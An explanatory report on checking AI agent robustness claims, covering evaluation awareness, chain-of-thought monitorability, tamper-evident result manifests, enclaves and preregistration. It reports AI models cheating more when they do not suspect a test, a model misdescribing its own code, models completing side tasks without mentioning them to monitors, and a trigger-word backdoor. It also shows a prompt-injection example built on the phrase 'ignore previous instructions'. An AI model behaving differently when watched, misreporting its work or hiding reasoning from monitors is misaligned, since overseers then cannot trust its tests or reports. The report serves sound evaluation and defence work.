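A model may write in its reasoning that it is probably in a test. If that belief also makes it more careful, the test overstates how robust it will be in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These are tentative results from one artificial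 task.

A model can also do worse when it misjudges a test's purpose, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), models in the study that correctly guessed that the evaluation was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting injected instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Presumably the second group mistook genuine warnings for attacks. The article also reports that, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

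A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the text alone can't settle whether it did. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found no written sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could partly distinguish test prompts from real conversations, and its scores were almost unrelated to what the models wrote. The classifier may have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so this result doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests without saying so.

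Counting mentions of a test is therefore not enough. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports strong internal signs of test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little information on how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A buyer needs that information to adjust a robustness score.

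The vendor of the retailer's agent could first split its adaptive test results by whether the agent wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose it did so for 200 of the 500 goals, and attackers achieved one of those goals (0.5%) and eight of the other 300 (2.7%). The overall rate is still 1.8%, but the rate when the agent mentioned no suspicion is above the vendor's 2% limit. With so few successes, the difference could be chance. It could also arise because clumsy attacks may be both easier to resist and more likely to make the agent suspicious. A better check is to run the same attacks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as customers named "Test User 1", and report both rates.

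### How much weight an explanation deserves

An explanation deserves more weight when independent evidence supports it. In the earlier example, the agent wrote that it should ignore instructions from sellers. If an evaluator has only this text, the report can state that the agent gave this explanation, but not that it acted on it. The agent might have tried to issue the refund anyway and failed because the tool crashed.

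The explanation is stronger evidence if it matches the logged actions. Suppose the trace shows that the agent opened the listing at step 4, wrote its explanation at step 5 and answered the customer at step 6, and that it never called the refund tool, although the tool was working. The report can then state that the agent read the attack and did not attempt the refund. Comparing the text with the actions can also expose false accounts. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described some solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. But even a perfect match doesn't show that the agent refused for the reason it gave.

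The vendor has to change the inputs to test whether the explanation is right. If it is, the agent should follow the same instruction when it comes from the retailer, and keep ignoring it in the listing however the seller words it. The vendor might run each version 100 times and get results like these, which are invented.

| Where the instruction appears | Refunds expected if the explanation is right | Refunds issued in 100 runs |
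|---|---|---|
| Seller's listing, after the phrase "ignore previous instructions" | Very few | 1 |
| Retailer's system prompt | Nearly all | 97 |
| Seller's listing, without the phrase | Very few | 30 |

The 97 refunds support the agent's explanation, because they show that the source of the instruction matters. But the explanation is incomplete. The 30 refunds show that the agent also relies on a stock attack phrase that never appears in its reasoning, and a seller who leaves the phrase out succeeds about 30% of the time. A report based on the explanation alone would have badly overstated the agent's robustness.

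If removing the phrase had made no difference, the explanation would have passed this test, although another change might still have made it fail. Bürger and colleagues point out that such experiments show what influences a model across many runs, but not why it gave a particular response. A vendor can't use them to prove the agent's actual reasoning during a disputed refund.

### Useful evidence or false assurance

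METR argues that most safety work doesn't need a complete and accurate account of a model's reasoning, as long as the text helps people detect bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this property monitorability, to distinguish it from faithfulness. METR's results support the argument. A monitoring model that was given the reasoning but not the clue flagged 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, including nearly all of those with very simple clues. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the other runs. If one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five flags would be false alarms, but a person could check them.

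Critics worry that a fluent explanation will persuade readers that an agent is safe when nobody has tested the explanation. Written reasoning could also lose much of its value if developers train models on how it looks. Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote openly about a hint even when they could have worked it out silently. They warn that this openness could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors, because the task does not require it. Zaman and Srivastava see a risk that developers will instead train models to mention hints without making the reasoning reflect how the models decide. Such a model would do better on the hint experiment but might be no easier to monitor.

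A model's written reasoning can become less informative even if the model was not trained to hide anything. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), a model with more controllable reasoning completed side tasks without mentioning them, although nobody had told it to conceal them.

Evaluators should read the reasoning, but mainly to find problems. A false alarm takes them an hour to check, whereas treating clean reasoning as proof of safety can lead them to report a real weakness as evidence of robustness. The vendor should therefore lower its confidence in the 98% claim if the reasoning is alarming, but should not raise it because of reassuring reasoning without also running a changed-input test. The report should also state whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning during training.

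## Protecting the evidence against alteration and selective reporting

A buyer usually gets the traces of the retailer's agent from the vendor, who wants them to look good. In the vendor's adaptive test, the attacker achieved 9 of 500 goals. Establishing a rate below 2% at 95% confidence would require at most 4, so changing five verdicts in the results file from "success" to "blocked" would make an inconclusive test look conclusive. The vendor could also test one version of the agent and sell another, remove the hardest attacks from the test set afterwards, or run the test ten times and publish only the best result.

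Cheap cryptographic tools can expose most of these changes, but they do little about discarded runs.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

Hashes can identify any file, not only a model's weights. SHA-256, a common method, produces a code usually written as 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A buyer who has the hash of the original results file can detect a change to even a single verdict. But anyone who edits the file can also calculate its new hash, so the buyer has to get the original hash from somewhere that person can't change it.

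A digital signature solves part of this problem. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An outsider who edits the file can't produce a valid signature, but the vendor can still sign a revised version and backdate it.

To prevent backdating, the vendor can send the file's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. This trusted timestamp proves that the file existed by then, but the vendor could still have obtained timestamps for two versions and shown only the better one.

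A public append-only log makes it harder to hide the other version. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't change or delete them unnoticed. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a log built as a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator supplies about 20 other hashes, from which a reader can recalculate the root. Outsiders have to keep copies of old roots, because otherwise the operator could rebuild the whole tree undetected.

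| Fault | What exposes it | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the test set, traces or results after the run | A hash from a source the editor doesn't control | Edits made before anyone calculated the hash |
| An outsider forges a report | The vendor's signature | Changes by the vendor |
| The vendor backdates a file | A trusted timestamp | A second version with its own timestamp |
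| The vendor replaces a published result | A public log | Results that the vendor never logged |
| The vendor sells a different agent from the one tested | A comparison of the running agent's hashes with those from the test | Changes to parts that nobody hashed |
| The vendor publishes the best of several runs | A plan registered in advance | Runs made before registration or in secret |

### A manifest and how to check it

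A manifest lists every file and setting behind a result, with the version and hash of each. The one below covers the vendor's adaptive test and shows only the first eight characters of each hash, all of which are invented.

| Item | Version | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Refund goals | 1.2, all 500 | 9d41c07e |
| System prompt | Commit 7c41e0a | 30b8f6a2 |
| Agent code and filters | 4.1 | e57a1d94 |
| Harness and container image | 2.3, image of 3 August 2026 | 06cc82fb |
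| Starting database | Copy of 2,000 orders | b1f93e58 |
| Grader | Database check 1.4 | 4a7d60c3 |
| Model | Snapshot of 3 August 2026 | None, weights not public |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, 8,000 tokens | c82e15b7 |
| Traces | All attempts at all 500 goals | 7f3096ad |
| Verdicts | 9 successes | 18e4db70 |

The vendor hashes the manifest, signs that hash, obtains a timestamp for it and enters it in a public log. One signature protects all the hashed files, because a change to any of them would change its line in the manifest. A verifier, such as an evaluator working for the retailer, then takes these steps:

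1. Get the vendor's public key from a source other than the report, and check the signature.
2. Check the timestamp, confirm that the log contains the manifest, and look for other entries about the same test.
3. Hash every file received and compare the results with the manifest.
4. Look for anything that could affect the result but is missing from the manifest.
5. Run the grader again on the saved databases, and count the successes.
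6. Ask for the same hashes from the agent now in use in the store, and compare them.

The last step matters because test scores often don't reveal that an agent has changed. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, altered one part of a system at a time, such as its prompt or its model, in ways that mostly kept the answers correct. A rule-based grader accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' responses on average. GPT-5-nano, a more capable grader, accepted 94.1%, presumably because it was better at recognising correct answers, which doesn't help detect a changed system. Swapping the model can even raise the score. In one comparison, the substituted model scored 100% and the declared one scored 92.8%.

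One of the alterations was a hidden instruction that took effect only when a request contained a trigger word. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary test, but 81% of its responses to 58 requests with the trigger word were harmful.

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on what any test of outputs can detect. Let ε be the average distance between the original and altered systems' output distributions on the test inputs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With N random inputs, the chance of flagging the altered system exceeds the chance of flagging the original by at most N × ε. If ε is 0.0001, the difference with 500 inputs is at most 5 percentage points. If ε is zero, the test cannot distinguish the two systems, however many inputs it uses.

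The hashes exposed all these alterations, but only because the manifest listed the altered parts. When the researchers raised the temperature, which their manifest omitted, a third of the outputs changed but all the hashes still matched. When they reworded the system prompt, its hash no longer matched, even though no decision changed. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask what changed, but it does not prove tampering.

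The vendor's manifest has two weaknesses that no signature can fix. It has no hash for the model, because the model's developer keeps the weights secret. And in step 6 the vendor's own computers calculate the hashes, so a dishonest vendor could send the expected hashes no matter what it was running.

### Committing to a secret test

When a tester keeps some attacks private, buyers have to trust that the tester didn't swap them after seeing how an agent handled them. The tester can remove this doubt with a commitment, published before the test:

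commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ test file),

where the salt is a long random number and ‖ means that one follows the other. Once the test is no longer in use, the tester publishes the file and the salt, and anyone can recalculate the hash.

The salt stops people from finding the contents by guessing. Suppose the tester commits to each attack separately, to reveal them one at a time, and writes them all from a template with one of 2,000 product names and a whole-dollar refund from $1 to $500. That allows only a million different attacks. Without a salt, a vendor could hash all of them within seconds and see which hashes match the published ones. With a 256-bit salt, the vendor would also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. Each attack needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would expose the other attacks to guessing. Even if nobody could guess a file's contents,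 a salt prevents someone with a leaked copy from confirming that it is genuine.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies the same method to grading. A grading model publishes a salted hash of its score before it receives the name of the model that wrote the answer, so it can't adjust the score afterwards. The hash doesn't show whether someone had already given the grader that name.

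The developer should also commit to a final version of its system before seeing the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a competition in which developers freeze their models before the organisers reveal any problems, and the organisers publish the problems and the harness afterwards. The vendor of the retailer's agent could log a hash of the agent's files before the tester sends the first attack.

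A tester can publish ten commitments and open only the most convenient one, so the report should list every commitment the tester made for that evaluation.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Sometimes the developer refuses to hand over the weights and the evaluator refuses to hand over the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. This is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs there. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the software it loaded. The protocol works as follows:

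1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's hash and the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check this statement. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
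4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in either one from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave publishes the overall result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to hashes of the model and the test. (The printed pseudocode signs only those two hashes. An implementation must sign the result as well, or someone could replace it.)
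6. When customers later use the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the tested one and refuses to run if it doesn't. Each reply comes with an attestation that the tested model produced it.

The last step solves the problem of the vendor who sends the expected hashes, because the hardware now vouches for them.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU, the type of processor that usually runs language models, and too little memory for the full model, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

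| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run, but the enclave only slightly more than doubled the price. The rest of the increase came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times compares the middle column with the last.) The enclave didn't cause the loss of accuracy either, since the compressed model did about as badly outside it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the loss to compression and a shorter limit on the model's input.

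They suggest that a developer could test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from the full one. The attestation would prove the compressed model's origin, but not that the two models behave alike.

### GPU enclaves and mathematical proofs

Newer hardware removes most of the overhead of running a model in an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with and without enclave protection. Protection slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, but by 30–40% when the software was badly configured. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured neither start-up time nor security. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar overhead, under 7% for an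 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of GPU enclaves. The Blackwell results show that this limitation no longer applies to models that fit on one machine.

Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken the protection of several enclave products. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so readers can choose which attestation to believe. But breaking one enclave is then enough to leak the weights or the test.

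In a test of an agent, the attestation doesn't cover the order database or the simulated customer if either runs outside the enclave, so someone could change what the agent receives.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the weights. It doesn't require trust in any hardware. In the protocol from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses a scoring rule and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only afterwards, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

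For a text of 512 tokens, producing a proof took 41–59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete evaluation. At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, one 200,000-token attempt by the retailer's agent would take about 14 hours to prove. The method also covers a score calculated from the model's output probabilities, not an agent that uses tools. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out the same limitation in an earlier system. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers such proofs too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters and uses enclaves instead.

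### Who uses these methods

Signed models are already in everyday use. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, with a manifest of file hashes. The signature lets a buyer confirm that a download is genuine, but it doesn't show how the model scored in a test.

The known uses of enclaves for evaluation results are mostly pilots. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test by the nonprofit with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* announces a more ambitious test. "Double-blind" presumably means that neither the evaluator nor the developer saw the other's secrets. Good Ventures lists a two-year grant of about $10.9 million to OpenMined for this kind of work, and NIST is collaborating with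 OpenMined to inform voluntary standards. Routine use of enclaves for published safety scores still appears rare, if it happens at all.

Websites that collect scores use simpler checks, and "verified" can mean different things on different sites. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced badges that "prove that the results can be reproduced". According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a score earns the badge if a valid token shows that the evaluation ran on the company's own service with a particular harness. This is good evidence of where the score came from, but weaker than repeating the evaluation. On EvalEval, a "verified" mark means only that an organisation submitted the results through its own account.

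### Genuine runs that mislead

According to Bicakci, attestation can show that the stated model processed the unaltered input in the stated environment, but not that the model made a good decision. Similarly, it can show that a test ran as stated, but not that the test was sound. For example, an enclave would attest PIGuard's 95.1% detection rate on material like its own training data, or a run in which every attack failed because the refund tool was broken.

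Verifying that a run is genuine also doesn't show how many other runs the vendor discarded. Suppose attackers succeed on 2.5% of goals, so the vendor's 98% claim is false. In one test of 500 randomly drawn goals, the chance of nine or fewer successful attacks is about 20%. If the vendor runs ten such tests, the chance of at least one result that low is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The vendor can then sign, timestamp and publish that run, and it will pass every step of the verifier's check.

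### Twenty-seven private variants

Selective reporting became a public controversy on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the leaderboard where Meta submitted its special version of Llama 4 Maverick. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image-task leaderboard. Developers could keep the results of such tests private and publish only the best variant.

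To show how much chance alone can add to the best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

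Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated that 50 private tests raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that any developer could test private variants, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

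A developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from chance variation even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap doesn't rebut the main criticism. The copies' 95% margins were roughly ±21 points, a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena is right that fresh votes remove this advantage, but a developer can still gain by picking the variant whose style Arena's voters happen to like. Whether that is a fault depends on whether readers take the score as a measure of voters' preferences or of general quality.

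Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants. The leaderboard has taken a milder approach. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, developers can still test several variants privately, but the released model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who release a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly.

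The vendor of the retailer's agent can apply the same remedy. It can test ten versions and keep the one that best resists attacks, as long as it then tests that version on new goals and reports only the second result as evidence for the claim.

### Registering runs in advance

A vendor can go further by publishing its plan before the first run, a practice called preregistration. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and many psychologists adopted the practice after a large project reproduced only 36% of the published findings it tested. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* measured anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher who hadn't committed to a plan could have reported almost any result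 by picking one combination.

The paper's template covers the exact models, prompts and settings, the main outcome, the rule for interpreting it, and how to treat refusals or unusable responses. It also asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. For tests of harmful behaviour, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds the categories of harm, the sampling method and the lowest failure rate that the test should be able to detect. The vendor's plan might read:

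> The vendor will test version 4.1 of the agent once, on 500 refund goals drawn at random from the tester's private set. An automated attacker gets ten attempts per goal and may learn from failures. A goal counts as achieved if any attempt produces a forbidden refund, or if the run crashes twice. The claim that the attack success rate is below 2% stands if four goals or fewer count as achieved. During development, the vendor tried six system prompts on 100 other goals.

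Under this plan, nine successes would not have supported the claim, and the vendor couldn't have moved the threshold afterwards. Evaluators can't list the attacks in an adaptive test in advance, but they can fix the attacker's budget and stopping rule in the plan. They can also include conditional steps, such as using a stronger attacker if the first one fails even when the defence is off.

The obvious way to cheat is to try many configurations, then register the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about their earlier tests, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. Evaluators can also make cheating harder by keeping the test secret and letting only an enclave decrypt it, so that the vendor can't practise on it elsewhere. The enclave could then log the start of every run, along with the hashes of the agent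 and the test, so that a discarded run would leave an entry with no result. For a hosted model, the provider's billing records could show whether the vendor made ten times as many requests as the published run required.

Registration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because such an experiment makes it easy to search for a flattering result. Some researchers think registration is pointless in these cases since anyone can run the experiment again, but publishing the code lets others repeat the final run without revealing the earlier ones.

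Registration remains optional in AI research, and *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that the field's publication venues did not require it. The reporting template by Reuel and colleagues includes a question about whether a public, timestamped plan existed before developers built the evaluation, so readers can at least see when there was no such plan.

### What each measure costs

The costs below are rough judgements, apart from the speeds discussed above.

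| Measure | Cost | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest, hashes, signature, timestamp and log entry | Very little once a script does the work | Every published result |
| Salted commitment | Almost nothing, if the tester keeps the salt safe | Every test with private items |
| Registered plan and a list of all runs | Some hours of planning, and less freedom to improvise | Any result that supports a safety claim or a comparison |
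| GPU enclave | A few per cent of speed, plus specialist engineering | The developer won't share the weights and the evaluator won't share the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About two minutes of computing per 512 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model | Small models and short tests, where the parties won't trust any hardware maker |

For the retailer's agent, the first three measures are enough to expose an edited file or a changed threshold, and the vendor can carry them out without anyone's permission. The vendor can't set up an enclave alone, because only the model's developer can load the secret weights into it. Unless the developer already offers an enclave, a retailer that can afford only one expensive measure would probably learn more by paying an independent evaluator to run a new test.

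## Assembling the report and deciding whether results can be compared

The vendor of the retailer's agent now has a precise claim, test results, traces and a signed manifest. It still has to decide what to put in its report, and the retailer has to decide whether it can compare the result with a rival vendor's. Several groups have published schemes for reporting evaluations. Most schemes cover capability tests, which measure what a model can do, so a vendor with a robustness claim has to combine parts of several.

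### What the main schemes ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for developers who report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who use it explain the threat, give an example question, and state the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version and the safeguards in force. They also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a human score for comparison or a reason for having none.

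The checklist's requirements for interpretation are unusually demanding. Developers must state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they registered that condition in advance, as the retail vendor did with its rule that a fifth successful attack defeats the claim. They must also state how long they had to interpret the results before release and report any notable disagreements.

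*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances of an evaluation. As McCaslin and colleagues describe it, evaluators report the resources they had, such as computing power and access to data, and any independent review of their work. For example, SecureBio would report that it had four days with OpenAI's Astra instead of the agreed five.

The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues differ from both because software fills in most of each card. The software draws on Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of evaluation results, and adds descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Readers can see which fields are empty, who reported a score, and whether different parties' scores agree. The cards contain no grades. They cover only what evaluators have published, so they omit many decisions made during the evaluation, such as a change after a pilot run.

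Two government documents give advice on both running automated tests and reporting them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of AI 800-2. AI 800-2 was probably still a draft in July, when the second document, *Best Practice* (2026), cited the draft version. *Best Practice* comes from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya.

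NAAIMES treats grading and generation differently. Evaluators should always grade every system by the same rules, but whether they should give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do. The same distinction applies to attacks. Fixed and adaptive tests generate them differently, but evaluators can grade both with the same check of the order database.

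The network also recommends that evaluators tune prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score. It calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. That would leave the vendor at most 150 of its 500 goals for the reported result, and even zero successes on 150 goals would only just support a 2% limit. The network adds that the size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share. A vendor with a strict limit should therefore set aside enough goals for the final test and tune on the rest.

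The network's guidance leaves agent testing, deliberate attacks and interpreting results to other documents, but the retailer needs help with all three.

### Requirements for robustness audits

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of requirements specifically for robustness audits. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and the practitioners agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. For 41 of the 43 requirements, at least three-quarters of the practitioners agreed.

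Comments from two practitioners led to a 44th requirement. Auditors should identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on, assess what would happen if these failed or changed, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. This requirement applies to the retailer's agent, which runs on another company's model.

The ratings show that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but nobody has yet tested in real audits whether they help auditors catch false claims. Some of the requirements, such as checking test data for errors, are also easy to agree with. The literature search covered only papers that mention practitioners and interviews or surveys, so it may have missed technical work on attacks. The 44th requirement came too late for the survey, so it has no ratings.

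Still, such a list meets a practical need. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness but does not provide a working procedure for a robustness audit. Providers who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Scheme | Main subject | Useful part for the retailer's agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
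| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Conditions that would refute the conclusion | No checklist item for keeping traces |
| *Audit Cards* | Circumstances of an evaluation | Resources, access and review | A research proposal, not an official standard |
| Reuel and colleagues (Evaluation Cards) | Published results for language models | A common format for scores and settings | Omits unpublished decisions |
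| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Practices for planning and running a test | Probably still a draft in July 2026 |
| NAAIMES | Automated capability tests | Separate tuning data, versions and full logs | Leaves out attacks and agents |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Robustness audits | Scope, dependencies and triggers for a new test | Untried in real audits |

### How complete published results are

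By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had applied their cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Their main figures suggest that reporting is very poor, but each figure depends partly on how the results reached the database.

The finding that 96.5% of results lack a basic detail comes from checking whether each result lists a temperature and a limit on output length, and whether results for agents also list the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. The output limit was missing for 95.6% of results and the temperature for 93.9%. But a setting that is missing from the database may be in the original publication. Many results come from leaderboards, and a program that copies the scores may miss a setting in a footnote. This could also explain part of the 0.0% figure for developers. However, the check is lenient, because a result that doesn't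 involve an agent passes with just two settings, even if nobody recorded the prompt. The 96.5% is therefore good evidence that outsiders can rarely rerun a test from the database alone, but weaker evidence about how much evaluators disclosed.

The median benchmark also has only three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%), mostly because the program that writes benchmark descriptions automatically has produced cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a card were 93% complete and the others 11%.

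Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% have results from only one party, which leaves about 900 that can be cross-checked. The true share of single-party pairs may be somewhat lower, because the software that matches names was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks in a test. If it treats two spellings of a benchmark as two benchmarks, a pair with results from two parties can be counted as two pairs with one party each. Well-known models get more outside attention. GPT-5, for example, has 213 results from 19 organisations, and 87% of those results come from third parties.

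Scores differ by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) where several organisations reported the same metric, but in only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, 166 models have results from at least two organisations, and only six entries exceed the threshold. The 181 groups must therefore be a much narrower set than all the results with several reporters, so the 51.9% does not mean that half of published scores conflict.

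The threshold is 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points for a percentage, regardless of how many questions the benchmark has. Suppose two organisations each run the same model once on the same questions, and the variance between runs averages 0.06 per question, as in the earlier example of margins of error. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points in about 43% of comparisons on a 30-question test, 11% on 100 questions and 0.1% on 500.

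Some of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because of different settings or grading. In other cases, the organisations may have tested different models. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another organisation reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. The cards also group dated snapshots under one model name, so a gap between two snapshots can look like a disagreement between two evaluators.

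The threshold can also be too high for robustness results. Attack success rates of 1% and 5% differ by 4 percentage points, so the cards would not flag the difference, even though one rate is five times the other.

### What a report may withhold

Full disclosure can help attackers. If the vendor publishes the wording of its nine successful refund attacks, dishonest sellers can use those attacks until the vendor fixes the agent. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

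Readers learn little from such a statement if it confirms only that someone reviewed the material. The independent body should say what it saw, whether the public summary is accurate, and whether anything withheld weakens the conclusion. For a refund agent, this body could be a security firm that the retailer trusts.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions that depend on the reader. The public gets enough to understand the result, such as how the evaluators built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with some artificial examples. Governments and oversight bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix weaknesses. The guide also recommends withholding a large share of the test items, because developers can use published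 ones to generate similar training data.

Evaluators should draw narrower conclusions when information is withheld from them. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to state what they could not inspect and how this limits their findings. For example, an evaluator who saw no traces can report only how many forbidden refunds went out.

Safety doesn't justify vendors withholding everything. An attacker gains very little from knowing the number of goals, the attempt budget, the snapshot or the harness version, but a buyer can't compare two results without them.

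### Testing by an outside party

Outside testers have less reason than the vendor to want a good score. They can also keep their test items from the developer and run the same test on several systems, which removes many of the differences in method that make reports hard to compare.

NIST launched a programme of this kind, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Owners of unpublished data contribute a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests every model on the same sealed data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results for one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk reports that the first tests cover models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tests appears to involve deliberate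 attacks, but the same arrangement would suit a robustness test if someone contributed a sealed dataset.

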